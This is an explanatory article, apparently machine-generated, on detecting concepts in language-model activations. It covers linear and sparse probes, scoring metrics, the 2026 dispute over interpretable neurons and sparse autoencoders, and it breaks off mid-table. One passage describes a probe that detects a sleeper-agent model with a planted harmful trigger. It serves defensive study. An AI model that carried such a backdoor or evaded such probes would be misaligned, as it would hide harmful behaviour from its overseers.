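# Detecting which learned concepts are active in neural network activations

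## What does it mean for a concept to be active?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes each prediction by doing a great deal of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Any meaning these numbers have arises during training, and interpretability research tries to work out what they represent. One of its basic tasks is detection, which means using the numbers computed for one word of a text to identify the concepts the network is representing at that point. Examples of such concepts are that the text is French, that it is about tennis, or that the answer being written is false.

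Here, a concept is a property of the input that a person can name. To detect which concepts are active, researchers either train a classifier on labelled examples or use an algorithm such as a sparse autoencoder to identify candidate concepts without labels. Both approaches rest on the same assumption about how a network stores the information it computes.

### Activation vectors

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. A series of layers then transforms these vectors. An activation vector is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token.

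Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP, which works on each token separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the token's vector. The vector that passes from layer to layer is therefore the sum of the original token vector and all the updates so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It does no processing of its own, and has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

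The neurons are the numbers in the middle step of the MLP. The MLP first multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix, which typically produces four times as many numbers as the stream has dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number separately (ReLU, for instance, turns negative numbers into zero), and a second matrix shrinks the result back to the size of the stream.

This matters for detection because coordinates play different roles in the residual stream and the MLP. If you rotated the whole space of the residual stream, and rotated every matrix that connects to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, but every coordinate would hold a different number. So there is no particular reason for any single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. The same rotation inside the MLP would change the model's behavior, because the nonlinear function acts on each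 coordinate separately. The neurons therefore form what researchers call a privileged basis, and it is at least reasonable to hope that a single neuron stands for a single concept. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained their classifiers on MLP neurons for this reason. In trained models, however, the stream's coordinates are less arbitrary than the theory implies. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

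### The linear representation hypothesis

If concepts need not line up with coordinates, where are they? The usual answer is that each one has a direction in activation space, and that the network represents several concepts at once by adding their directions together. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols:

x = b + Σ zᵢ cᵢ dᵢ

Here x is the activation vector and b is a constant offset. The sum runs over all the features, which are the units of representation we assume the network itself uses. Feature i has a direction dᵢ, a vector of length 1. zᵢ is 1 if the feature is present on this input and 0 if it is absent, and the magnitude cᵢ is how strongly the network expresses it. The set of features with zᵢ = 1 is called the support.

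Many statements of the hypothesis combine z and c into one number. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) does this, and gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of this headline should contain, in one vector, tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. The version with separate symbols follows *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which generates artificial activation vectors for testing detectors. It first samples which features are on, then samples a magnitude for each of those. Its standard set-up has 16,384 features, of which 34 are on in an average vector. The hypothesis also assumes this sparsity, since any one piece of text involves few of the many possible concepts.

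"Linear" describes only how the network represents a result after computing it. Whether a text is sarcastic may be a very complicated function of its words, but the hypothesis is that the network represents the answer by adding a multiple of a fixed vector to its activations.

A case with two dimensions shows how detection would then work. Let "is French text" have the direction d₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and "is a question" the direction d₂ = (0.8, −0.6). Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Let b = (1, 2). For a French question with magnitudes 5 and 2, the activation vector is

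x = (1, 2) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0.8, −0.6) = (5.6, 4.8).

We can recover each concept's magnitude by subtracting b from x, which leaves (4.6, 2.8), and taking the dot product with that concept's direction. This gives 4.6 × 0.6 + 2.8 × 0.8 = 5 for French and 4.6 × 0.8 − 2.8 × 0.6 = 2 for the question, which are exactly the original magnitudes. For a French statement, x is (4, 6), and the same two operations give 5 and 0. Neither coordinate of x is enough to measure a concept, because each depends on both concepts. The first, for example, increases both when the text is French and when it is a question.

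Real models fit the equation well enough that classifiers built on it work for many concepts, and adding a direction to the activations often changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists two clear exceptions: days of the week, which some models represent around a circle, and numbers, which some represent on a spiral. A circle has no single direction along which "Tuesday" grows. So the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, looks false. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample could be one of the other features. The survey concludes that such a claim is testable only once it specifies the model, layer, feature and data. That seems right, and it means the equation is a working approximation that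 fits some concepts better than others.

The two-dimensional example was simple because it had as many dimensions as concepts. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not all perpendicular. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Features whose directions are not perpendicular interfere with one another. Suppose the example had a third concept, "is about tennis", with direction (1, 0), and only that concept were active, with magnitude 5. The dot products would be 3 for French and 4 for the question, although the text is neither French nor a question. Networks can tolerate this interference when features are sparse, because few are active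 at once, and in high dimensions the overlaps are far smaller than here. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks built for the purpose. For large language models it remains a hypothesis, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses, though most detection methods assume it.

### Whose concepts?

Nothing in the equation guarantees that a direction dᵢ matches anything a person would name. In the best-known example, researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a network that plays the board game Othello, to tell whether the piece on each square was black or white. The classifiers were only 62–75% accurate. Changing the labels to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, raised accuracy to 99%, as Lee and colleagues recount. The first classifiers did poorly because of their labels, even though the activations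 already contained a simple representation of the board.

A person and a model may also divide concepts at different levels of detail. For example, someone may look for "is French text" when the model has one feature for French nouns and another for French verbs. Some features may have no human name at all. Elhage and colleagues imagine a protein-folding network that discovers a chemical structure unknown to chemists. It would be odd to deny that this is a feature just because nobody has named it yet. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) leaves open which of a network's features correspond to human concepts, and warns that the examples in well-known demonstrations may not be typical.

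Researchers have not agreed on what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts four uses in the literature: single neurons, directions, the units of a sparse autoencoder, and the components of a circuit (a subnetwork that carries out some task). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) ranks the nature of features among the most significant unanswered questions, even though there are methods designed to find them.

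### Probes, and how to score them

A linear probe is the simplest detector. Somebody collects activation vectors, labels each one according to whether the concept is present, and fits a weight vector w and a constant β so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

is close to 1 on the positive examples and close to 0 on the negative ones. The dot product w·x collapses the whole activation vector into one number, and the rest of the formula squeezes that number into a probability. The probe raises an alarm when p exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. The weight vector w need not equal the concept's own direction d. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, keep the two apart, because a good w has to respond to the concept and also to ignore everything else that may be active.

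Every alarm is either true or false, and every case of the concept is either caught or missed. The standard scores follow from the counts:

- Precision = true alarms / all alarms.
- Recall = cases caught / all true cases.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low.
- AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC needs no threshold. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being recall plotted against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves.)

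Precision and recall can also help with the grain problem. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that when the neurons a probe selects have high recall and low precision, the model may be representing something broader than the label, or the neurons may respond to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests a feature narrower than the label, such as French nouns.

Low precision can also arise simply because most concepts are rare. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, the base firing rates range from 0.05% of inputs, or one in 2,000, to 40%. For example, a concept might occur on 1 token in 1,000, and a detector might catch 99% of true cases and raise a false alarm on only 1% of the other tokens. In a million tokens, the detector would correctly flag 990 of the 1,000 tokens that have the concept and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 that don't. Only 990 of its 10,980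 flags would be right, a precision of about 9%. The table compares this with the same detector's result on a test set in which half the tokens have the concept.

| Per million tokens | Half of tokens have the concept | 1 in 1,000 has it |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 495,000 | 990 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,990 |
| Recall | 99% | 99% |
| Precision | 99% | 9% |
| F1 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The detector is the same in every column. To reach even 50% precision on the rare concept at the same recall, its false-alarm rate would have to fall tenfold, to about 0.1%. Accuracy does not reveal this low precision, since the detector is right on 99% of tokens, and one that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9%. AUC does not reveal it either, because it does not depend on how common the concept is. Any detector that can reach 99% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate has an AUC of at least 0.98.

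Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a "sleeper agent", a model with a planted trigger that switches it to harmful behaviour. The probe's direction was the difference between two average activation vectors, one from prompts in which the assistant answers yes to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and one from prompts in which it answers no. The probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUC above 99%. That is a striking result for such a crude method, but a developer can't infer from the AUC alone how many false alarms the probe would raise if the trigger appeared once in ten million requests.

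### In the vector, active, or strong

Three questions are easy to run together here, and a method that answers one of them may be no use for the others.

One question is whether the activations contain information about the concept at all, and taken literally, the answer is nearly always yes. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. It also presents an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's vectors for all its tokens. The activations therefore contain everything that follows from the text, including properties the model has never computed. It is more useful to ask whether a *simple* readout, such as a linear probe, can extract the information. Even if it can, that does not establish that the model uses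 the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

The value of z in the equation represents whether the concept is active on this input, which is separate from whether the activations carry information about it. A probe that correctly classifies an English sentence as "not French" shows that the activations carry information about the language, even though the French concept is inactive. High accuracy across a test set is evidence about the layer and the concept in general, but z must be determined separately for each token, and the arithmetic for rare concepts applies each time.

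An active concept also has a strength, the value of c. A probe's p measures confidence, not strength. The training labels were only yes or no, so strongly French and mildly French passages had the same target, and both can end up at 0.99. The raw dot product is a better candidate for measuring strength. When concept directions are perpendicular, it gives both presence and strength: zero means the concept is absent, and any other value is its magnitude. When directions overlap, the dot product is ambiguous. A value of 3 for French may come from a French text at magnitude 3 or from an English text about tennis.

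## Can a few neurons reveal a concept?

A linear probe gives a weight to every coordinate of the activation vector, often thousands of them, so a good score does not show which coordinates matter. Sparse probing limits the probe to a few neurons. If a probe that reads a single neuron can distinguish French text from other text, a researcher can study that neuron directly, by reading the passages that activate it or by switching it off. The limit also makes it harder for the probe to fit accidental patterns in its training data.

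In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used the method to look for more than 100 concepts in seven language models. Some of the neurons they found seemed to detect a single concept, while others fired on many unrelated phrases. In late 2026, several researchers re-examined neurons with newer models and better tools, and argued that the phrases had seemed unrelated largely because people had misinterpreted what the neurons were detecting.

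### How sparse probing works

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe in which at most k neurons have a weight other than zero. It reads each neuron's activation just after the MLP's nonlinear function, and researchers fit it by logistic regression, the method behind the probability formula given earlier. The procedure goes like this:

1. Run labelled text through the model and record the activation of every neuron in one layer.
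2. Choose a set of k neurons.
3. Fit a new logistic regression to those k neurons alone.
4. Compute precision, recall and F1 on text held back from training.
5. Repeat with other values of k and in other layers.

Gurnee and colleagues lowered k from 256 to 1. If F1 is near its maximum at k = 1, one neuron tracks the concept closely, at least on the test data. If F1 climbs slowly as k grows, the model may spread the concept over many neurons, or the human label may cover several things that the model represents separately.

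Choosing the neurons is the hard step. One layer of the largest model in the study has 16,384 neurons, which form about 730 billion sets of three and about 10¹⁹ sets of five. The best set may not contain the neurons that perform best individually, so building a set one neuron at a time can miss it. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

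Scoring neurons individually can miss the best pair. Suppose a researcher wants two neurons that detect French text, and that tennis is equally common in French and in other languages. Neuron A has activation 1 on text that is either French or about tennis, 2 on text that is both, and 0 otherwise. Neuron B has activation 1 on text about tennis and 0 otherwise. Neuron C fires on French text but is wrong a fifth of the time. The best pair is A and B, because A − B is 1 on French text and 0 on everything else. But B on its own carries no information about language, so a method that scores neurons individually will rank it last and pick A and C.

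| Method | How it chooses neurons | Does it find A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | Scores each neuron by the gap between its average activation with and without the concept | No |
| Mutual information | Scores each neuron by how much its activation reduces uncertainty about the label | No |
| L1-regularised weights | Fits a probe to all neurons with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, then keeps the largest weights | Yes, unless the penalty is strong |
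| Adaptive thresholding | Fits a probe, drops the neurons with the smallest weights, refits, and repeats down to k | Usually |
| Optimal sparse probing | Searches for the best set of k neurons and proves that no other set is better | Yes |

The two methods that score neurons individually can also disagree. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0.5 on all French text and either 0 or 1, equally often, on everything else. The activation determines the label, so their mutual information is as high as possible, but the difference of means is zero. The difference of means is the more useful score here, because no single threshold on the neuron separates the classes and a logistic regression can't use it.

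Gurnee and colleagues proposed the last two methods in the table. Adaptive thresholding is fast, but it never brings back a neuron it has dropped. Optimal sparse probing, which is practical only for small k, uses a cutting-plane algorithm. The algorithm solves a series of simplified problems, each giving a tighter bound on how well any set of k neurons could do, and stops when the best set found so far meets the bound.

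The proof of optimality is useful because, without it, a poor F1 could mean either that the method picked the wrong neurons or that no k neurons would have done better. But the proof covers only the neurons included in the optimal search. To save time, both of the new methods first discard all but the neurons with the largest differences of means, so they could discard neuron B before that search starts.

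### What the negative examples do

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, which may not be the concept the researcher intended. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians, whose positive examples are politicians' names. A model might have a neuron for politicians, but it might also have one for anything political, including "The Democratic Party", or one for people in general. The table shows which of these neurons would score well with different negative examples.

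| Negative examples | Neuron for politicians | Neuron for anything political | Neuron for any person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people who are not politicians | Well | Well | Badly |
| Random tokens | Well | Well | Well |
| Political text that names nobody | Well | Badly | Well |

Random tokens are the easiest negative examples to collect but the least informative, because very few of them are about people or politics. Using both other people's names and political text as negatives would rule out both of the wrong neurons here. But somebody has to think of each rival concept first. For example, a neuron for famous people would still pass unless the other names were famous too.

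Labels pose a separate problem when a concept such as "is French text" describes a whole passage. Researchers could label every token in the passage as French, but the relevant neuron may fire on only some of them, and nobody knows in advance which. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged each neuron's activations over the passage and trained the probe on the averages. Averaging loses detail, since a neuron for French nouns and one for French verbs both have raised averages on French passages. To tell them apart, the group then recorded each neuron's activation on every token.

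### What the 2023 experiments found

The seven models belong to Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. They range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same data, which makes it easy to compare models of different sizes. The concepts came from ten collections, including the language of a text, the programming language of a piece of code, parts of speech, capitalisation, two-word phrases, and facts about people such as their occupation.

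The two-word phrases gave the clearest evidence that neurons can be misleading. "Social security" is two tokens, and its meaning differs from those of "social" and "security" separately. For 21 such phrases, the group looked for neurons that fire on the whole phrase but not on either word in other contexts. They found many single neurons that did this almost perfectly, but when tested on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For example, a neuron in the smallest model fires both on "prime factors" and on a phrase beginning "International Coven". The original test didn't reveal this because its negative examples all closely resembled the target phrase, such as "social" followed by some other word.

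Looking at a neuron's strongest activations doesn't solve this either. Across 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of that neuron's top 20 activations were on one fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 would have concluded that the neuron detects a piece of German spelling.

A model can use such neurons in combination. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on many other inputs, in some cases more strongly than on the phrase. But these other inputs mostly differ from neuron to neuron, so adding the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

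Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three neurons has activation 4 on "social security" and 6 on one other phrase, which is different for each neuron. No threshold on a single neuron can isolate "social security", because the neuron's activation is higher on its other phrase. The sum of the three activations is 12 on "social security" and only 6 on each of the other phrases, so a threshold of 9 on the sum works. The scheme suits phrases in particular because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so the other phrases can't occur together and push the sum over the threshold.

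Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. They also found supporting evidence in the model's weights. In idealised models, neurons that jointly represent phrases in this way have large input weights and large negative biases, so they stay at zero unless the input matches strongly. In the Pythia models, the product of the two was far larger in roughly the first quarter of the layers than in the rest, which fits the idea that early layers assemble tokens into phrases.

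For concepts that describe a whole passage, by contrast, the group found neurons, mostly in middle layers, that fire almost only on French text, on US patent documents or on code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

They then fixed some of these neurons at zero and measured the change in the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. In the 70M model, zeroing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left other text nearly unaffected. In the 6.9B model, zeroing one of its own French neurons raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but we would expect this result if bigger models spread their processing of French over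 proportionally more neurons. Either way, a neuron can be a good detector of French even when it has little effect on how the model handles French.

Model size had no consistent effect on how many neurons a probe needed. Larger models represented programming languages and facts about people with fewer neurons. Parts of speech and two-word phrases needed about the same number at every size. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models needed the fewest. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that two processes work against each other. A larger model can dedicate a neuron to a concept that a smaller one hardly represents, but it can also split a broad concept across several neurons. For example, it might replace a single neuron for text in capitals with separate ones for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals would then need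 more neurons, even though each neuron is more specific.

### What a good score can hide

A neuron can have low precision or recall for a concept because it responds to a set of words that matches no standard grammatical category. Probing for passive verbs in the 6.9B model turned up a neuron with high recall and low precision. It fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on participles used to describe nouns. Probing for verbs turned up a neuron with high precision and low recall, which fired on most verbs but not on passive verbs or a few other kinds.

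Superposition also produces low precision with high recall. The phrase neurons all had higher recall than precision, but they were not detecting a broader version of "social security". We can distinguish the two cases only by examining the false alarms. If they resemble the target, the neuron is probably broader than the label, and if they have nothing in common with it, the neuron is polysemantic, meaning it fires for several unrelated concepts.

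If a probe for athletes does badly with one neuron but well with several, the model may store "athlete" in superposition. It may also have one neuron for soccer players, one for basketball players and so on, which would make "athlete" a union of simpler concepts. Counting how many of the neurons fire on each athlete can distinguish the two cases, because several fire together under superposition but only one fires under a union.

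The same count fails for a conjunction, a concept made up of several simpler ones that must all hold. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons related to a person's gender and to whether the person is alive. A probe for living female soccer players might therefore need three neurons, for "living", "female" and soccer. All three would fire together on every positive example, and F1 would rise from k = 1 to k = 3, just as with neurons in superposition. So a good k-sparse probe shows that k neurons are enough to detect the concept, but not how the model represents it. To go further, one has to examine each neuron on inputs outside the concept and decide whether its responses make sense. This requires judging which inputs are related, which is largely what the 2026 dispute is about.

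The athlete neurons were also broader than they first seemed. Averaging their activations for each vocabulary token showed that most respond to anything about a particular sport, including its players' names. The hockey neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada.

One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. But in ordinary text, less than half of its firings were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. The score was so high because the negative examples were random tokens, which rarely include section titles.

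Suppose that 1 token in 1,000 belongs to a paper title and 2 in 1,000 belong to a section title, and that the neuron fires on all of these and on nothing else. A test set with 1,000 paper-title tokens and 1,000 random others will contain only about two section-title tokens, so precision is about 1,000/1,002 and F1 is about 0.999. In running text, only one firing in three is on a paper title, so F1 is 0.5. This test set has too few near misses, whereas the phrase neurons were tested only against near misses. A good test needs both near misses and unrelated text, plus a search through raw text for cases nobody thought to include.

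Even the French neuron may not respond to only one concept. It fires on French names in English sentences, which one could count as an error or as part of the concept. It might also fire on something so rare that no sample contained it. Gurnee and colleagues thought their best neurons each responded to one concept, but said this was extremely difficult to prove.

Sparse probing can also miss neurons. If two neurons carry the same information, the best small set needs only one of them, so finding the other requires removing the first and searching again. Because each probe reads a single layer, it will miss a concept that the model builds up across several layers. A probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information it detects. The French experiment determined this for one concept by removing the neuron.

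### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Polysemantic neurons led many researchers to stop studying neurons and look for directions instead. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that this was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped write the early research on image models that made superposition the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. The most famous of these neurons, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that both share.

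Part of Cammarata's evidence comes from training improved versions of InceptionV1. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. With newer architectural features and no change in size or training data, he counts 99–100% of that layer's neurons as easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had more general neurons, with one for many kinds of car where a bigger network had several for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to pack unrelated concepts together, the smaller versions should have done so more. This is decent evidence against that explanation for this model, though an image classifier has far fewer things to represent than a language model does.

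For language models, the essay gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They count "poles" instead of neurons. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here g and u are learned vectors and x is the layer's input. SiLU is a function that is close to zero for clearly negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so g·x works as a gate. The other factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can fire strongly in either direction, and each direction is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two clean poles. A detector can still use such a neuron if it takes account of the sign.

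These numbers are far from those of an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, published in 2023, which counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools explain part of the difference. For example, a neuron that fires on text about the Titanic also seemed to fire for some unrelated reasons. A closer look showed that it was often firing because the next word was going to be "boat", which the tool had missed because it only examined the preceding text.

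But part of the change also depends on what one counts. Cammarata says the percentages vary with the cut-off for weak activations and with what one regards as a single thing. The Titanic neuron, for example, also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. When he examined some samples more closely and counted strong activations, he put the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer to 97%, but those samples were small. He calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

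Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mess to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's concept branches during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Knowing this history makes the neuron easier to understand but doesn't make it a better detector. When it fires, it could still be responding to either the letters or the phrase, so a probe trained to find one of them would have poor precision.

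In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's more systematic November companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

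Next, Tigges and colleagues took each neuron's strong firings and traced the earlier neurons that caused them and the later ones that used their output. They grouped firings with similar causes and uses into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode, or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their effect. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

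Finally, they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, a model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Text written using the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

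That last test is hard to pass by luck. The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks, because random passages are easy negatives. Describing the Colorado neuron as "US states" would still have done well, since few random passages mention any state. The simulation is a stricter test, because it has to reproduce how strongly the neuron fires on each token, and it has more room for improvement.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) directly challenges the claim that few neurons matter at a time. It repeats the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), the *share* of neurons needed falls as the models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total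 number of neurons grows much faster than the share falls, so larger models need more neurons per token.

| Model family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

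Goodfire's 7.8% figure also excludes the model's one shared expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire's test left untouched. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai find that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. With a better rule, which ranks all the neurons together, the model needs 12%.

A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token, and each of them could still be easy to describe. But a complete description of what is active on that token, written in neurons, would be very long, and longer for larger models, whereas detecting one chosen concept is a much smaller task.

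### Firing on a concept and contributing one

The third study of late 2026 separates two properties that the word "polysemantic" tends to run together. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, carried out in Anthropic's Fellows programme, looks at what a neuron adds to the model as well as what makes it fire. The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons:

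output = Σ aⱼvⱼ (plus a constant, in some models)

The activation aⱼ depends on the input, but the vector vⱼ is fixed after training, so neuron j can only add multiples of vⱼ to the residual stream. A neuron might fire on two unrelated kinds of input and still add a multiple of the same vector in both cases.

Their main example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of Meta's open models. It fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". The neuron looks thoroughly polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description written from the inputs that activate it doesn't mention John.

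Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' output vectors to other layers, the vectors kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread widely, since corrupting one of the model's answers usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something connected with the fact.

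These results are encouraging for understanding how a model computes its answer. They help less with detection, because a detector has to infer the concept from the activation. If the John neuron fires equally often on password crackers and on Gospels, its precision as a detector of either subject is 50%, even if it never contributes two concepts at once. It would be much better at detecting that the model is about to output "John". The 1% figure is therefore compatible with the phrase neurons in Pythia, which fired on unrelated inputs. Gurnee and colleagues did not measure what those neurons contributed.

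The "social security" neurons also might not look selective under Goodfire's approach of focusing on strong activations. Some unrelated inputs activated those neurons more strongly than "social security" did, so raising the cut-off would exclude the phrase before it excluded those inputs. The main figures in the 2026 work come from different and much newer models, so both sets of findings may be correct for the models they describe.

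Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models close to full capacity. This would explain some of the disagreement. The stream has to compress much more, since it has fewer dimensions than the MLP and carries the output of every earlier layer. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, that is another reason to train sparse probes on neurons rather than on the stream. But the argument is mostly theoretical, and it conflicts with Gurnee and colleagues' reading of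 the early layers of Pythia.

Other researchers doubt that the new findings change very much. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Christopher Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of Gurnee's co-authors in 2023, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

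Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Researchers could have a short label for nearly every neuron in a model and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce a single word. Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's objection applies more strongly to the essay than to the November studies, which tested their descriptions and measured the effect of removing neurons. All of this work is on open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it carries over to their unpublished architectures.

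The most direct test of neurons as detectors is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the second half of the Fellows' study. Shone and Dunlap tried to detect harmful text without training anything on labelled examples. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them, and their contributions to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

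## How are active concepts found without labelled examples?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find concepts without labelled examples, whereas a probe can only find a concept that somebody has already thought of and labelled. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector using only a few of its many units, which are called latents. Each latent acts as a detector, but nobody chooses beforehand what it detects, so researchers have to work out its meaning after training. Groups led by Trenton Bricken and Hoagy Cunningham applied the method to language models in 2023.

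### Inside a sparse autoencoder

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the basic design. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a list f, with one number per latent:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

A decoder then turns f back into an approximation of x:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has one row per latent, and W_dec has one column per latent. The two b's are constant offsets. Training sets both matrices and both offsets. The decoder has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with fᵢ in place of zᵢcᵢ. A latent is active if its fᵢ is above zero, and the value of fᵢ estimates the magnitude.

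Here is a toy SAE with three latents and two dimensions. French and tennis have the directions they had earlier, (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and a third latent stands for computer code. Let b_dec = (1, 2), and let every entry of b_enc be −0.5. The input is a French text about tennis, with magnitudes 5 and 2:

x = (1, 2) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (1, 0) = (6, 6)

Subtracting b_dec leaves (5, 4). The encoder takes the dot product of this vector with each latent's encoder row, adds −0.5, and replaces negative results with zero.

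| Latent | Encoder row | Before ReLU | f | Decoder column | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (0, 1.25) | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 4.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (2.7, 3.6) |
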